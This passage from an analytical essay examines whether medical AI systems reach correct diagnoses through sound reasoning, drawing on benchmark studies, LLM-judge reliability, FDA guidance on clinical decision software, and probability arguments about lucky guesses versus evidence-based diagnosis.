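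Other researchers have sorted wrong diagnoses by cause. In *CDEG* (2026), a study of systems that gather evidence over many steps, 50.4% of errors occurred when decisive evidence was missing. In another 37.6%, the system had the evidence but gave it too little weight. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) lists premature closure among five types of error. In one of its cases, a model kept favouring a diagnosis of melanoma under the nail even after scans and tissue samples had pointed to a benign tumour. Reviewers for *MedRoundsQA* read 943 failed consultations by three models and found that in 30% of them the model never asked the few questions the reviewers considered decisive.

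Failures like these do allow a rough estimate of how many correct diagnoses were lucky. Suppose a system that lacks the decisive evidence guesses, and that a guess is right with probability *g*. Then

lucky correct diagnoses = (wrong diagnoses without the evidence) × *g* / (1 − *g*)

GPT-4o was wrong in 68% of its *MedRoundsQA* consultations, and the reviewers found that it had not asked decisive questions in 28% of the errors they read. At that rate, about 19 in every 100 consultations end in a wrong diagnosis made without decisive evidence. If one in ten diagnoses made without that evidence is correct by luck, there should be about 2 lucky diagnoses per 100 consultations, or 7% of GPT-4o's correct ones. If three in ten are correct by luck, there should be about 8, or 26%.

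Nobody has measured *g* for these cases, so the range is only a guide. It also leaves out systems that obtained the evidence and ignored it, and counting them would raise the faulty share. But reviewers who know a diagnosis was wrong may be quick to decide that a question was missing, which would make the estimate too high.

### Evidence from images and exam questions

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, examined the explanations that GPT-4 gave for its answers to questions about medical images. They found that many correct answers came with flawed explanations. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, cite the study as finding this in up to a third of cases.

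Lucky guesses would not produce so many correct answers with flawed reasoning. If a model answers 80% of five-option questions correctly, and all its wrong answers are failed guesses with a one-in-five chance of success, then it guessed on 25 questions in every 100 and got five right by luck. Those five are about 6% of its correct answers. Most of the flaws must therefore have been mistakes that did not prevent the right answer.

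One likely reason is that a model can often answer correctly without the image. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* tested the same kind of model on exam questions with images. The model answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images did not help. Such a model could describe an image wrongly and still give a diagnosis that the text supports.

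Moëll and colleagues later found no flaws in the reasoning behind DeepSeek R1's 93 correct exam answers. But the test was too easy to reveal many lucky guesses. The model got only seven questions wrong, and if those were all random guesses among five options, we would expect only about two other guesses to have been right.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning still occur in newer tests, though these give examples instead of a rate. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such case and another in which partly correct reasoning led to a wrong answer. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which covers medical calculations, gives an example in which a model invented several things in its reasoning but still reached the right number.

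*From Scores to Steps* also shows why it is hard to automate a count of correct answers that rest on poor reasoning. Checking how a system used the evidence appears to be considerably harder than checking its answer. The paper's checking program, a language model, agreed with experts 97.8% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 78.3% of the time on whether the tested model had taken the right values from the patient's record.

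### Evidence from published cases

Larger studies compare a model's explanation with one written by doctors. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built a test called MedR-Bench, which includes 957 diagnostic cases from published reports. They gave five models from late 2024 and early 2025 the cases and had GPT-4o split each explanation into steps. GPT-4o discarded steps that only repeated something or added nothing, and looked up the rest online. Two of the resulting scores matter here:

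- factuality, the share of the remaining steps that agree with medical sources
- completeness, the share of the steps in the original case report that the model's explanation includes

With all the test results available, every model diagnosed more than 80% of the cases correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 89.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored highest on factuality, at 98.2%, and scored 83.3% on completeness. Qwen's QwQ scored 84.0% on factuality and 80.0% on completeness. Human evaluators checked samples of GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with 99% of those on factuality and 90% of those on completeness.

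Even when few steps are faulty, many explanations can contain an error. If an explanation has eight steps and errors occur independently, 13.5% of explanations contain at least one error when factuality is 98.2%, and 75% do when it is 84.0%. In practice, errors probably cluster in harder cases, so fewer explanations would be affected.

Qiu and colleagues report these averages for right and wrong diagnoses together, but the models were mostly right, so the averages still give some indication of how complete the explanations for correct diagnoses were. Gemini's accuracy was at least 83%. Even if its explanations for wrong diagnoses had all been complete, those for correct diagnoses would have contained about 80% of the reference steps on average. So on this test, correct diagnoses typically came with most of the reasons that doctors gave.

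Factuality is a weaker measure of whether the patient's symptoms justified the diagnosis, because GPT-4o checked the steps against medical sources, not the patient's record. The step "Jaw pain suggests giant cell arteritis" is medically correct, so it could pass even if the patient had denied having jaw pain.

Wu and colleagues tried to examine only correct diagnoses. They had each model answer 897 difficult published cases ten times each. If any of the ten diagnoses for a case was right, they picked a right one at random and examined its explanation. Another model, o4-mini, checked how many of the clinicians' reasons the explanation included, and a physician agreed with 84 of 89 of its decisions.

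DeepSeek-R1 did best, including 64.2% of the reasons. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, included 32.4%. Most of the omissions were other possible diagnoses or symptoms that ruled out a more common disease. But DeepSeek-R1 was right at least once in only 48% of the cases, so more than half of the explanations in its average accompanied wrong diagnoses. Its average for correct diagnoses could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Wu and colleagues could narrow this range by reporting separate averages for correct and wrong diagnoses.

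They also found signs that reasoning and accuracy improve together. Models that included more of the clinicians' reasons were generally more accurate (a correlation of 0.71). When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on clinicians' reasoning from 13,092 other cases, the share of reasons it included rose from 32.4% to 48.6%, and the share of cases it got right at least once in ten attempts rose from 28.7% to 42.5%. But the training material also contained the diagnoses, so the reasons may not have caused the gain in accuracy. Longer explanations also included more of the reasons (a correlation of 0.79), so a high share may partly reflect length.

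*A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method that also penalises a model for claims it adds to the published reasoning. The method splits both the published reasoning and the model's into single claims, matches them one to one, and calculates F1 from the matches.

They applied this to 24 case reports in internal medicine. The model receives the history, the examination and routine test results, then the images one by one, and finally the most decisive test results. It never chooses a question, so despite the format this is evidence about complete cases. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also scored dialogues that GPT-4.1 had written from the published articles, with the answers in front of it:

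| Measure | Written from the article | o4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis, F1 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning, F1 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Image findings, precision | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 5.00 | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Usefulness of the reasoning, 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 2.29 | 2.12 |

Both models wrote well-organised explanations that left out much of the evidence the diagnosis required. About nine in ten of their claims about the images matched nothing in the article. Some of those claims may have been true, since authors do not describe everything visible in an image. Even the dialogues written from the article had unmatched claims. But the gap between 0.62 for those dialogues and 0.12 for the models is too large for this to explain all of it.

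These results provide little evidence about correct diagnoses, because both models usually got the diagnosis wrong as well. Language models did all the scoring. Clinicians who tried scoring informally found it hard to apply a single overall score consistently.

### A study in which diagnosis and reasoning agree

The strongest evidence against a gap in quality between models' diagnoses and their reasoning comes from Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. They gave ten models the records of 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes. Pairs of specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient and written down their reasoning. A jury of three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) then scored each model's diagnosis and its reasoning from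 1 to 5.

The scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they ranked the outputs identically. The correlation covers 3,033 pairs of cases and models, which is puzzling because ten models and 300 cases make at most 3,000. The two scores never differed by three points or more, so a diagnosis with full marks never came with reasoning that scored 1 or 2. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

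If the reasoning scores are sound, correct diagnoses in this study almost never had very poor explanations. But the same jury scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning, and it could see the reference diagnosis. Jurors will probably think less of an argument when they know its diagnosis is wrong, and they may overlook gaps when they know it is right.

The jury also did not see the patient's record, so it could not detect invented symptoms. It is less clear whether the jury saw the specialists' reasoning. Bassett and colleagues write in one place that it did not, but in another that an explanation had to match that reasoning closely to score well.

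The study's reliability figures are consistent with one of the jury's two scores, for diagnosis and reasoning, influencing the other. The specialists had scored one model's output for each case, and the jury's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.66 for reasoning. The jury's reasoning scores agreed more closely with its own diagnosis scores than with the specialists' reasoning scores. Inconsistent human scoring probably explains part of this, because a second panel's reasoning scores correlated with the first panel's at only 0.31. A fairer test would have one judge score the diagnosis and another score the reasoning, with the second judge able to read the record but unaware of the reference diagnosis.

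*CLExEval* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such juries. It collected 5,600 expert annotations of explanations that models wrote as researchers hid more and more of the case. The explanations stayed persuasive even as the diagnoses got worse. Language models acting as judges approved a substantial fraction of a set of outputs that experts had found to be wrong, and one judge approved every output it validly scored. The jury in Johannesburg had the reference diagnosis, which should have kept it from approving wrong diagnoses, although it would not have helped the jury spot a fluent but poor explanation of a correct one.

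Even perfectly fair scores would not rule out pattern matching. Suppose the system with the two-week rule for giant cell arteritis writes the same textbook explanation each time, and 30 of 100 patients whose headache has lasted that long have the disease. Judges who compare its output with the specialists' would score both its diagnosis and its reasoning high in those 30 cases and low in the other 70. The two scores would correlate almost perfectly, although the system considered only how long the headache had lasted.

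When a system writes an explanation to fit its diagnosis, the explanation will be about as good as the diagnosis. The questions it asks don't depend on the diagnosis in this way, and in MedDDC-Eval, question coverage was almost unrelated to diagnosis scores.

Bassett and colleagues have better evidence that the models used the records. They accidentally supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read, then noticed and ran the models again with legible ones. The scans themselves were available both times. With legible reports, the combined score for diagnosis, reasoning and safety rose for six of the seven models they compared, by up to 0.37 points on the five-point scale. Only Claude Opus 4.1 did not improve. This is what one would expect if the models read the reports, but the averages do not show how many correct diagnoses would have been the same without the reports.

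In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical facts or concepts behind each answer. They then removed these from the question one at a time. Removing one changed the answer 21% of the time when the original answer was correct and 40% of the time when it was wrong. They see the low figure for correct answers as a sign that models often take a shortcut to the answer and add plausible reasons afterwards.

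That may be so, but a diagnosis can also survive the loss of one symptom because another is enough. Wrong answers also tend to be less stable. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, gave a different answer about 27% of the time when asked the same question again, and removing a concept changed its answers 28% of the time. The experiment shows that a convincing list of reasons isn't proof that each reason mattered, but not that four-fifths of them were irrelevant.

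### Why the estimates differ

Differences in difficulty alone could explain much of the spread. If every wrong answer were a failed guess, and one guess in five succeeded, a model that got 90% of cases right would have guessed about 3% of its correct answers. On a harder test where it got only 30% right, that share would be 58%. Not every wrong answer is a guess, so the real shares should be lower, but the contrast helps explain why Moëll and colleagues could find nothing wrong on an exam that DeepSeek R1 nearly always passed. It also means that the share of correct answers resting on faulty reasoning in easy cases will not carry over to hard ones.

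How well a system reasons also depends on whether it has to obtain the evidence itself. Qiu and colleagues also tested models that received the history and physical examination but had to request further tests. Given one round of requests, DeepSeek-R1 asked for 44% of the tests that the doctors had used. It still diagnosed 72% of the patients correctly, compared with 90% when it had all the results. Factuality fell for most of the models, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that missing results make a model more likely to invent its reasoning. A system in a dialogue often has even less information, so studies of complete cases probably understate how often its correct diagnoses lack support.

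The result for a single explanation can depend on how a fault is defined. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses the patient in dialogue A and writes only that jaw pain and a tender scalp suggest giant cell arteritis. Both statements agree with medical sources, so factuality is 100%. If the published case gives six reasons, including why migraine is unlikely, the explanation contains a third of them. A doctor asked whether anything in it was wrong would probably say no. MDDial's reliability score is based on the system's questions rather than its explanation, and most of DialoGPT's correct diagnoses fell short on it.

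The reference diagnosis may be wrong. Bassett and colleagues had their most senior specialists review the 20 cases in which the models and the original specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists when both were measured against the senior specialists' diagnoses. These cases were unusual because they were chosen for the disagreement, but in some of them the jury had presumably marked down a sound explanation because it led to a different diagnosis.

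Finally, the studies tested models of very different ages. The figure of up to a third comes from a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old. Newer models may well do better. In the Johannesburg study, GPT-5.1 scored highest for reasoning, with 3.49, while the older and cheaper o4-mini scored 2.97. But the newer studies measure other things, so it is unclear how far the share of correct answers with flawed explanations has fallen. GPT-5 still had the problem, since Gu and colleagues found it justifying correct answers with details of images it had never received.

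## Whether the reasoning matters if the diagnosis is right

Patients want to know what is wrong with them so that someone can treat it. If a system names the right disease often enough, they may not care how it got there. The argument that accuracy is enough rests on three assumptions:

- The test cases resemble the patients the system will meet.
- The accuracy figure reflects the harm that the system's errors do.
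- Nobody needs to check an individual diagnosis.

If all three hold, two equally accurate systems will do equal good and harm, even if one questions patients carefully and the other guesses from their opening sentence. Any harm from poor reasoning would already have shown up as errors in the test. Medicine often judges treatments by their results in the same way. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked.

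Some physicians also put the diagnosis first. For *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians who had read diagnostic conversations by doctors and language models. One said that "if the diagnosis is wrong, even the clearest inquiry logic won't help." Another called an accurate diagnosis the prerequisite for effective treatment. These comments mean that good questioning can't make up for a wrong diagnosis, but they don't show that a right diagnosis makes up for bad questioning.

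When physicians compared whole consultations, they gave the questioning a good deal of weight. In each of nine cases, six language models and three physicians questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Another 37 physicians ranked the results, with a reference answer to consult, and scored seven qualities from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues estimated how strongly each score affected the ranking (a larger number means a stronger effect):

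| Quality | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|
| Overall clinical acceptability | 0.58 |
| Logic of the questioning | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | 0.36 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | 0.33 |
| Completeness of the treatment plan | 0.26 |
| Completeness of the diagnosis | 0.23 |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | 0.18 |

The standard errors are 0.07 to 0.09, so the questioning counted about as much as accuracy, but not clearly more. The qualities also overlap, since scores for accuracy and reasoning had a correlation of 0.76 in the study's pilot phase. A ranking only shows what physicians value, which may not be what helps patients. Settling that question requires examining the three assumptions.

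### Whether the test cases resemble the patients

A system can learn a cue that works only under local conditions. If a hospital's eye clinic sends patients to the headache service only when it suspects giant cell arteritis, a system trained there might diagnose the disease in anyone who mentions a recent visit to an eye doctor, and it would often be right. The same cue would be almost useless in a hospital that checks the eyes of everyone over 60. A test on the first hospital's patients would not reveal the problem, but a doctor who read the transcripts might notice that the system always asks about eye appointments and never about jaw symptoms.

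*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known real case, which involves a model that predicted deaths rather than diagnoses. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

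Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers could not tell whether the neural network had learned this pattern or others like it, so they chose a less accurate model that they could interpret.

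A larger and more varied test would expose the eye-clinic cue if it included the second hospital and reported each hospital's results separately. It would probably not have exposed the asthma rule. The rule would have predicted correctly wherever hospitals gave patients with asthma extra care, so adding more such hospitals would only have made it look better established. Reading the simpler model exposed the rule at no risk to anyone, whereas exposing it by results alone would have meant letting the model decide who was admitted, and patients might have died.

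Testers can only test for differences between patients that they think of. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, raised this problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. According to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency reasons that nobody can test a system on everything a user might type, just as nobody tests doctors on every situation they might meet.

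The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is a good defense of judging systems by their accuracy, since they would then be tested on the patients they serve. Innolitics, which advises manufacturers and has long argued for this approach, points out that monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted.

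But monitoring requires someone to establish the right diagnosis for each patient, and in the clinic study of AMIE more than half of the reference diagnoses had no test to confirm them. Monitoring also detects a dangerous tendency only after patients have been exposed to it. The system may change too, so accuracy measured before an update may not hold afterwards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that many devices will rely on another company's model, and that the FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect updates to that model and respond to them.

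Knowing what a system relies on can help predict whether its accuracy will carry over to a new hospital. Jaw pain is likely to remain a useful sign of giant cell arteritis because the poor blood supply that causes it does not vary between hospitals. A system that relies on a visit to the eye doctor may be less accurate elsewhere, since only a referral policy links the visit to the disease. The system still needs testing in the new hospital, where patients may describe jaw pain in words it misinterprets, but knowing what it relies on helps a tester decide which changes to worry about.

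### Whether accuracy reflects harm

Accuracy counts every error the same. In the earlier example of 100 patients with headaches, the guesser was right 80 times but missed both cases of giant cell arteritis, while the questioner was right 78 times and found both. Suppose that missing giant cell arteritis does *w* times as much harm as any other error. The total harm is then

guesser: 18 + 2*w*

questioner: 22

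The questioner does less harm whenever *w* is greater than 2. The disease can cause blindness if untreated, so most people would set *w* far higher. At *w* = 50, the questioner's total is 22 and the other system's is 118.

A defender of accuracy can accept this and switch to a weighted score:

average harm = Σ *c*(*d*, *r*) / *N*

Here *c*(*d*, *r*) is the harm of diagnosing *d* in a patient whose reference diagnosis is *r*, and it is 0 when the two match. The score still doesn't depend on how the system reached its diagnosis, so the main argument holds.

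However, someone has to choose the weights, since MTDiag's harm tiers sort errors by kind but do not assign numbers. False alarms need a weight too. In Innolitics' summary of the FDA's paper, sending everyone to the emergency department counts as a harm. If all 22 of the questioner's errors were false alarms for giant cell arteritis, and each did five times the harm of an ordinary error, the questioner's total would be 110, almost as high as the guesser's 118.

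Dangerous diseases are often rare, which makes it hard to test how often a system misses them. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of patients with giant cell arteritis, a tester would need 59 such patients and no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At a rate of 2 cases per 100 people with headaches, finding 59 would take nearly 3,000 people with headaches, and the test would cover only one disease. The tester could collect known cases from hospital records instead, but those would tend to be the cases that doctors had managed to recognise.

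Transcripts provide evidence much faster than outcomes do. Any older patient with a new headache might have giant cell arteritis, so the system has a reason to ask every such patient about the jaw, the scalp and vision. If it asks none of these questions in 200 such conversations, and the patients do not volunteer the answers, a tester can suspect, before seeing a single case, that the system will miss the disease. Someone who cares only about outcomes should welcome this early warning, but it is not conclusive, because a system might detect the disease by asking about something else.

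Diagnostic accuracy, however it is weighted, also omits harm from what the system recommends next. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study objected to some of the models' treatment plans, including two that would have been unsafe even with the right diagnosis. One model suggested large amounts of fluid for a patient with a kidney injury after heart failure, whose weakened heart could not have coped. Another suggested high-dose diuretics, which make the body lose water, for a patient with tuberculosis, without accounting for the patient's severe malnutrition.

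### Whether anyone needs to check a diagnosis

If a system were almost always right, a doctor who checked its diagnoses could make things worse. Let *A* be its accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong diagnoses that the doctor rejects, and *r* the share of its correct diagnoses that the doctor rejects by mistake. Even if the doctor always finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, checking raises accuracy only if

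*c*(1 − *A*) > *rA*

or, equivalently, if *c*/*r* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). For a system that is right 90% of the time, the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a correct one. At 99%, the factor is 99. At 56%, AMIE's figure for real clinic patients, it is only about 1.3. Checking is therefore well worth it at that level of accuracy, though it might not be for a much better system.

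The doctor needs evidence to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. If the system passes on only the diagnosis "giant cell arteritis", dialogues A and C look the same. If it also passes on the history, the doctor can see three confirmed symptoms in A. In C, the doctor can see that nobody asked about those symptoms, and can then ask the patient about them.

A correct diagnosis may also do no good if the doctor can't see the grounds for it and so doesn't believe it. In Xu and colleagues' study, most of the doctors and models failed to identify a rare neurological disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right, but its reasoning was incoherent and didn't support the diagnosis with evidence. In another case, a physician complained that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are unlikely to adopt such diagnoses when the stakes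 are high. A correct diagnosis would still count toward the model's accuracy score even if a doctor rejected it.

US rules give the doctor's ability to check a specific legal role. Under a 2016 law, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, sets out how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption. Broadly, the software must:

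1. not process medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
2. work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment
4. let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it

To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software needs, how it works and how they tested it. The output should also show the professional what is known and unknown about the patient, including any missing data. In dialogue C, a system that followed this advice would have to state that it had no information about the patient's jaw, scalp or vision.

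One of the guidance's examples comes close to a medical dialogue system. The software gives a professional a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may name a single disease if the alternatives are highly improbable, as long as the professional reviews and finalises the result. FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software that meets the other conditions.

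Software for urgent decisions does not meet the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA adds that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It is uncertain whether suspected giant cell arteritis would count as urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still has not explained when a decision is "time critical".

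The guidance only partly supports the case for visible grounds. It isn't binding, and it doesn't forbid systems whose grounds nobody can see. Such a system remains a device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. Accuracy could be much of the evidence for that. In effect, review by a professional and testing overseen by the FDA are alternative safeguards. A clear account of the basis for a diagnosis also doesn't prove that the system used the patient's answers.

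Patients are less able than doctors to check a diagnosis. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients meets the definition of a device, even if it gives good explanations for them. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper allows for a higher risk rating when the user is a patient, because patients cannot check the output.

Many doctors would rather not carry this responsibility either. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how these devices perform, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for the system as a whole, since a doctor cannot reconstruct its training and test results. But the maker will never meet the person with the three-week headache, and somebody who has that person's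 history is better placed to notice that it doesn't support the diagnosis.

### Asking little and having no grounds

The FDA is considering assessing these systems somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency's discussion paper as suggesting a comparison with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". According to Innolitics, the paper proposes testing how well a system gathers information, including whether it asks follow-up questions and avoids premature closure. This test could go wrong if testers equate good information gathering with thoroughness, because good doctors are often not thorough.

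Experienced doctors can recognise many diseases from a few cues. For *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka observed physicians working through simulated cases, some with actors as patients. The physicians began forming hypotheses very early in the encounter, and how thoroughly they gathered information only weakly predicted their accuracy.

Checklists can rank doctors in the wrong order. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Hodges and colleagues had medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors interview actors who played psychiatric patients. Examiners marked what each person covered on a checklist and also gave an overall rating. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

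A list of must-ask questions for a medical dialogue system is a similar checklist, and it could rank a system that asks every question above one that goes straight to the decisive question. In MedDDC-Eval, question coverage is only weakly linked to diagnosis scores, which gives the same reason for caution. These findings are strong reasons against requiring a minimum number of questions and against treating a low coverage score as proof of bad reasoning.

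The experienced doctors had evidence from what the actors said and did, and they needed less of it because they knew what to look for, so their results do not show that a diagnosis needs no grounds. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study scored the logic of the questioning partly on whether it included only necessary questions that helped narrow down the possible diagnoses. By that standard, a long interview can score lower than a short one.

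A system that sends the 74-year-old for urgent tests without asking anything has excellent grounds, because the patient opens with all the typical symptoms. The system in dialogue C asks four questions and still has almost no grounds for its diagnosis, so ranking the two by the number of questions they ask would put the wrong one first. A good diagnostician would reconsider the 74-year-old's diagnosis if the scalp, jaw and eye symptoms were absent, whereas the system in dialogue C had no information about any such symptoms.

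Cao and Chen's method can accommodate a short interview, because an opening statement can satisfy an obligation as well as an answer can. It also checks for faults such as ignored contradictions and unsupported claims, which can occur in an interview of any length. A profile based on guidelines could still require more than an expert needs, so an unresolved obligation is a reason to review the case but doesn't prove a fault.

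A doctor may pick up on a patient's colour or way of sitting without being able to say what they noticed, and still have real grounds for a diagnosis. A system that communicates only by text can't observe the patient this way. Whatever it knows about this particular person must be in the history or in records it received, where a tester can look for it.

The system may also have data on how common each disease is, which count as grounds for a diagnosis too. If 80 of every 100 patients with a headache have a tension-type headache, the data justify 80% confidence in that diagnosis even if the system asks the patient nothing, but they don't justify ruling out the conditions that the other 20% have. In dialogue C, the same figures count against the diagnosis of giant cell arteritis, since only 2 of the 100 have it.

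### One lucky guess and a thousand right answers

Suppose a tester sees only that a system's diagnosis is correct and wants to know whether it was a lucky guess. The system either picks at random from four diseases and is right 25% of the time, or uses the patient's answers and is right 90% of the time. A correct diagnosis is 0.90/0.25 = 3.6 times as likely if the system uses the answers. If the tester thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand, the chance that the system uses the answers rises from 50% to 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it picks at random.

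After ten correct diagnoses in a row, the ratio is 3.6¹⁰, or about 366,000. After a thousand, luck would not be a believable explanation. Hogan and Ceusters imagined a seer who diagnosed diabetes from a horoscope. If the seer were right about a thousand patients in a row, it would be sensible to conclude that the seer was getting information from somewhere, perhaps from how the patients looked.

If a system diagnoses a thousand patients without an error, its error rate for patients drawn in the same way is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Those patients would have little reason to worry about the system's reasoning, and to that extent the argument for accuracy is right.

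Unlike the random guesser, the system that diagnoses giant cell arteritis for any headache lasting more than two weeks, and a tension-type headache for the rest, could reliably get all thousand test cases right. It would do so if every patient with giant cell arteritis had had the headache for more than two weeks and every patient with a tension-type headache for less. So would a system that bases its diagnoses on jaw pain, scalp tenderness and vision, if those symptoms separated the patients equally well. Each correct diagnosis is then equally likely from either system, so the ratio is 1, and 1¹⁰⁰⁰ is still 1. Even a thousand correct diagnoses don't help the tester work out which of the two systems produced them.

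If ten of the thousand patients had instead had a tension-type headache for three weeks, the two-week rule would have misdiagnosed those ten and scored 99%, which most testers would consider very good. In a clinic where half the patients have had a tension-type headache for three weeks, the same rule would misdiagnose that entire half.
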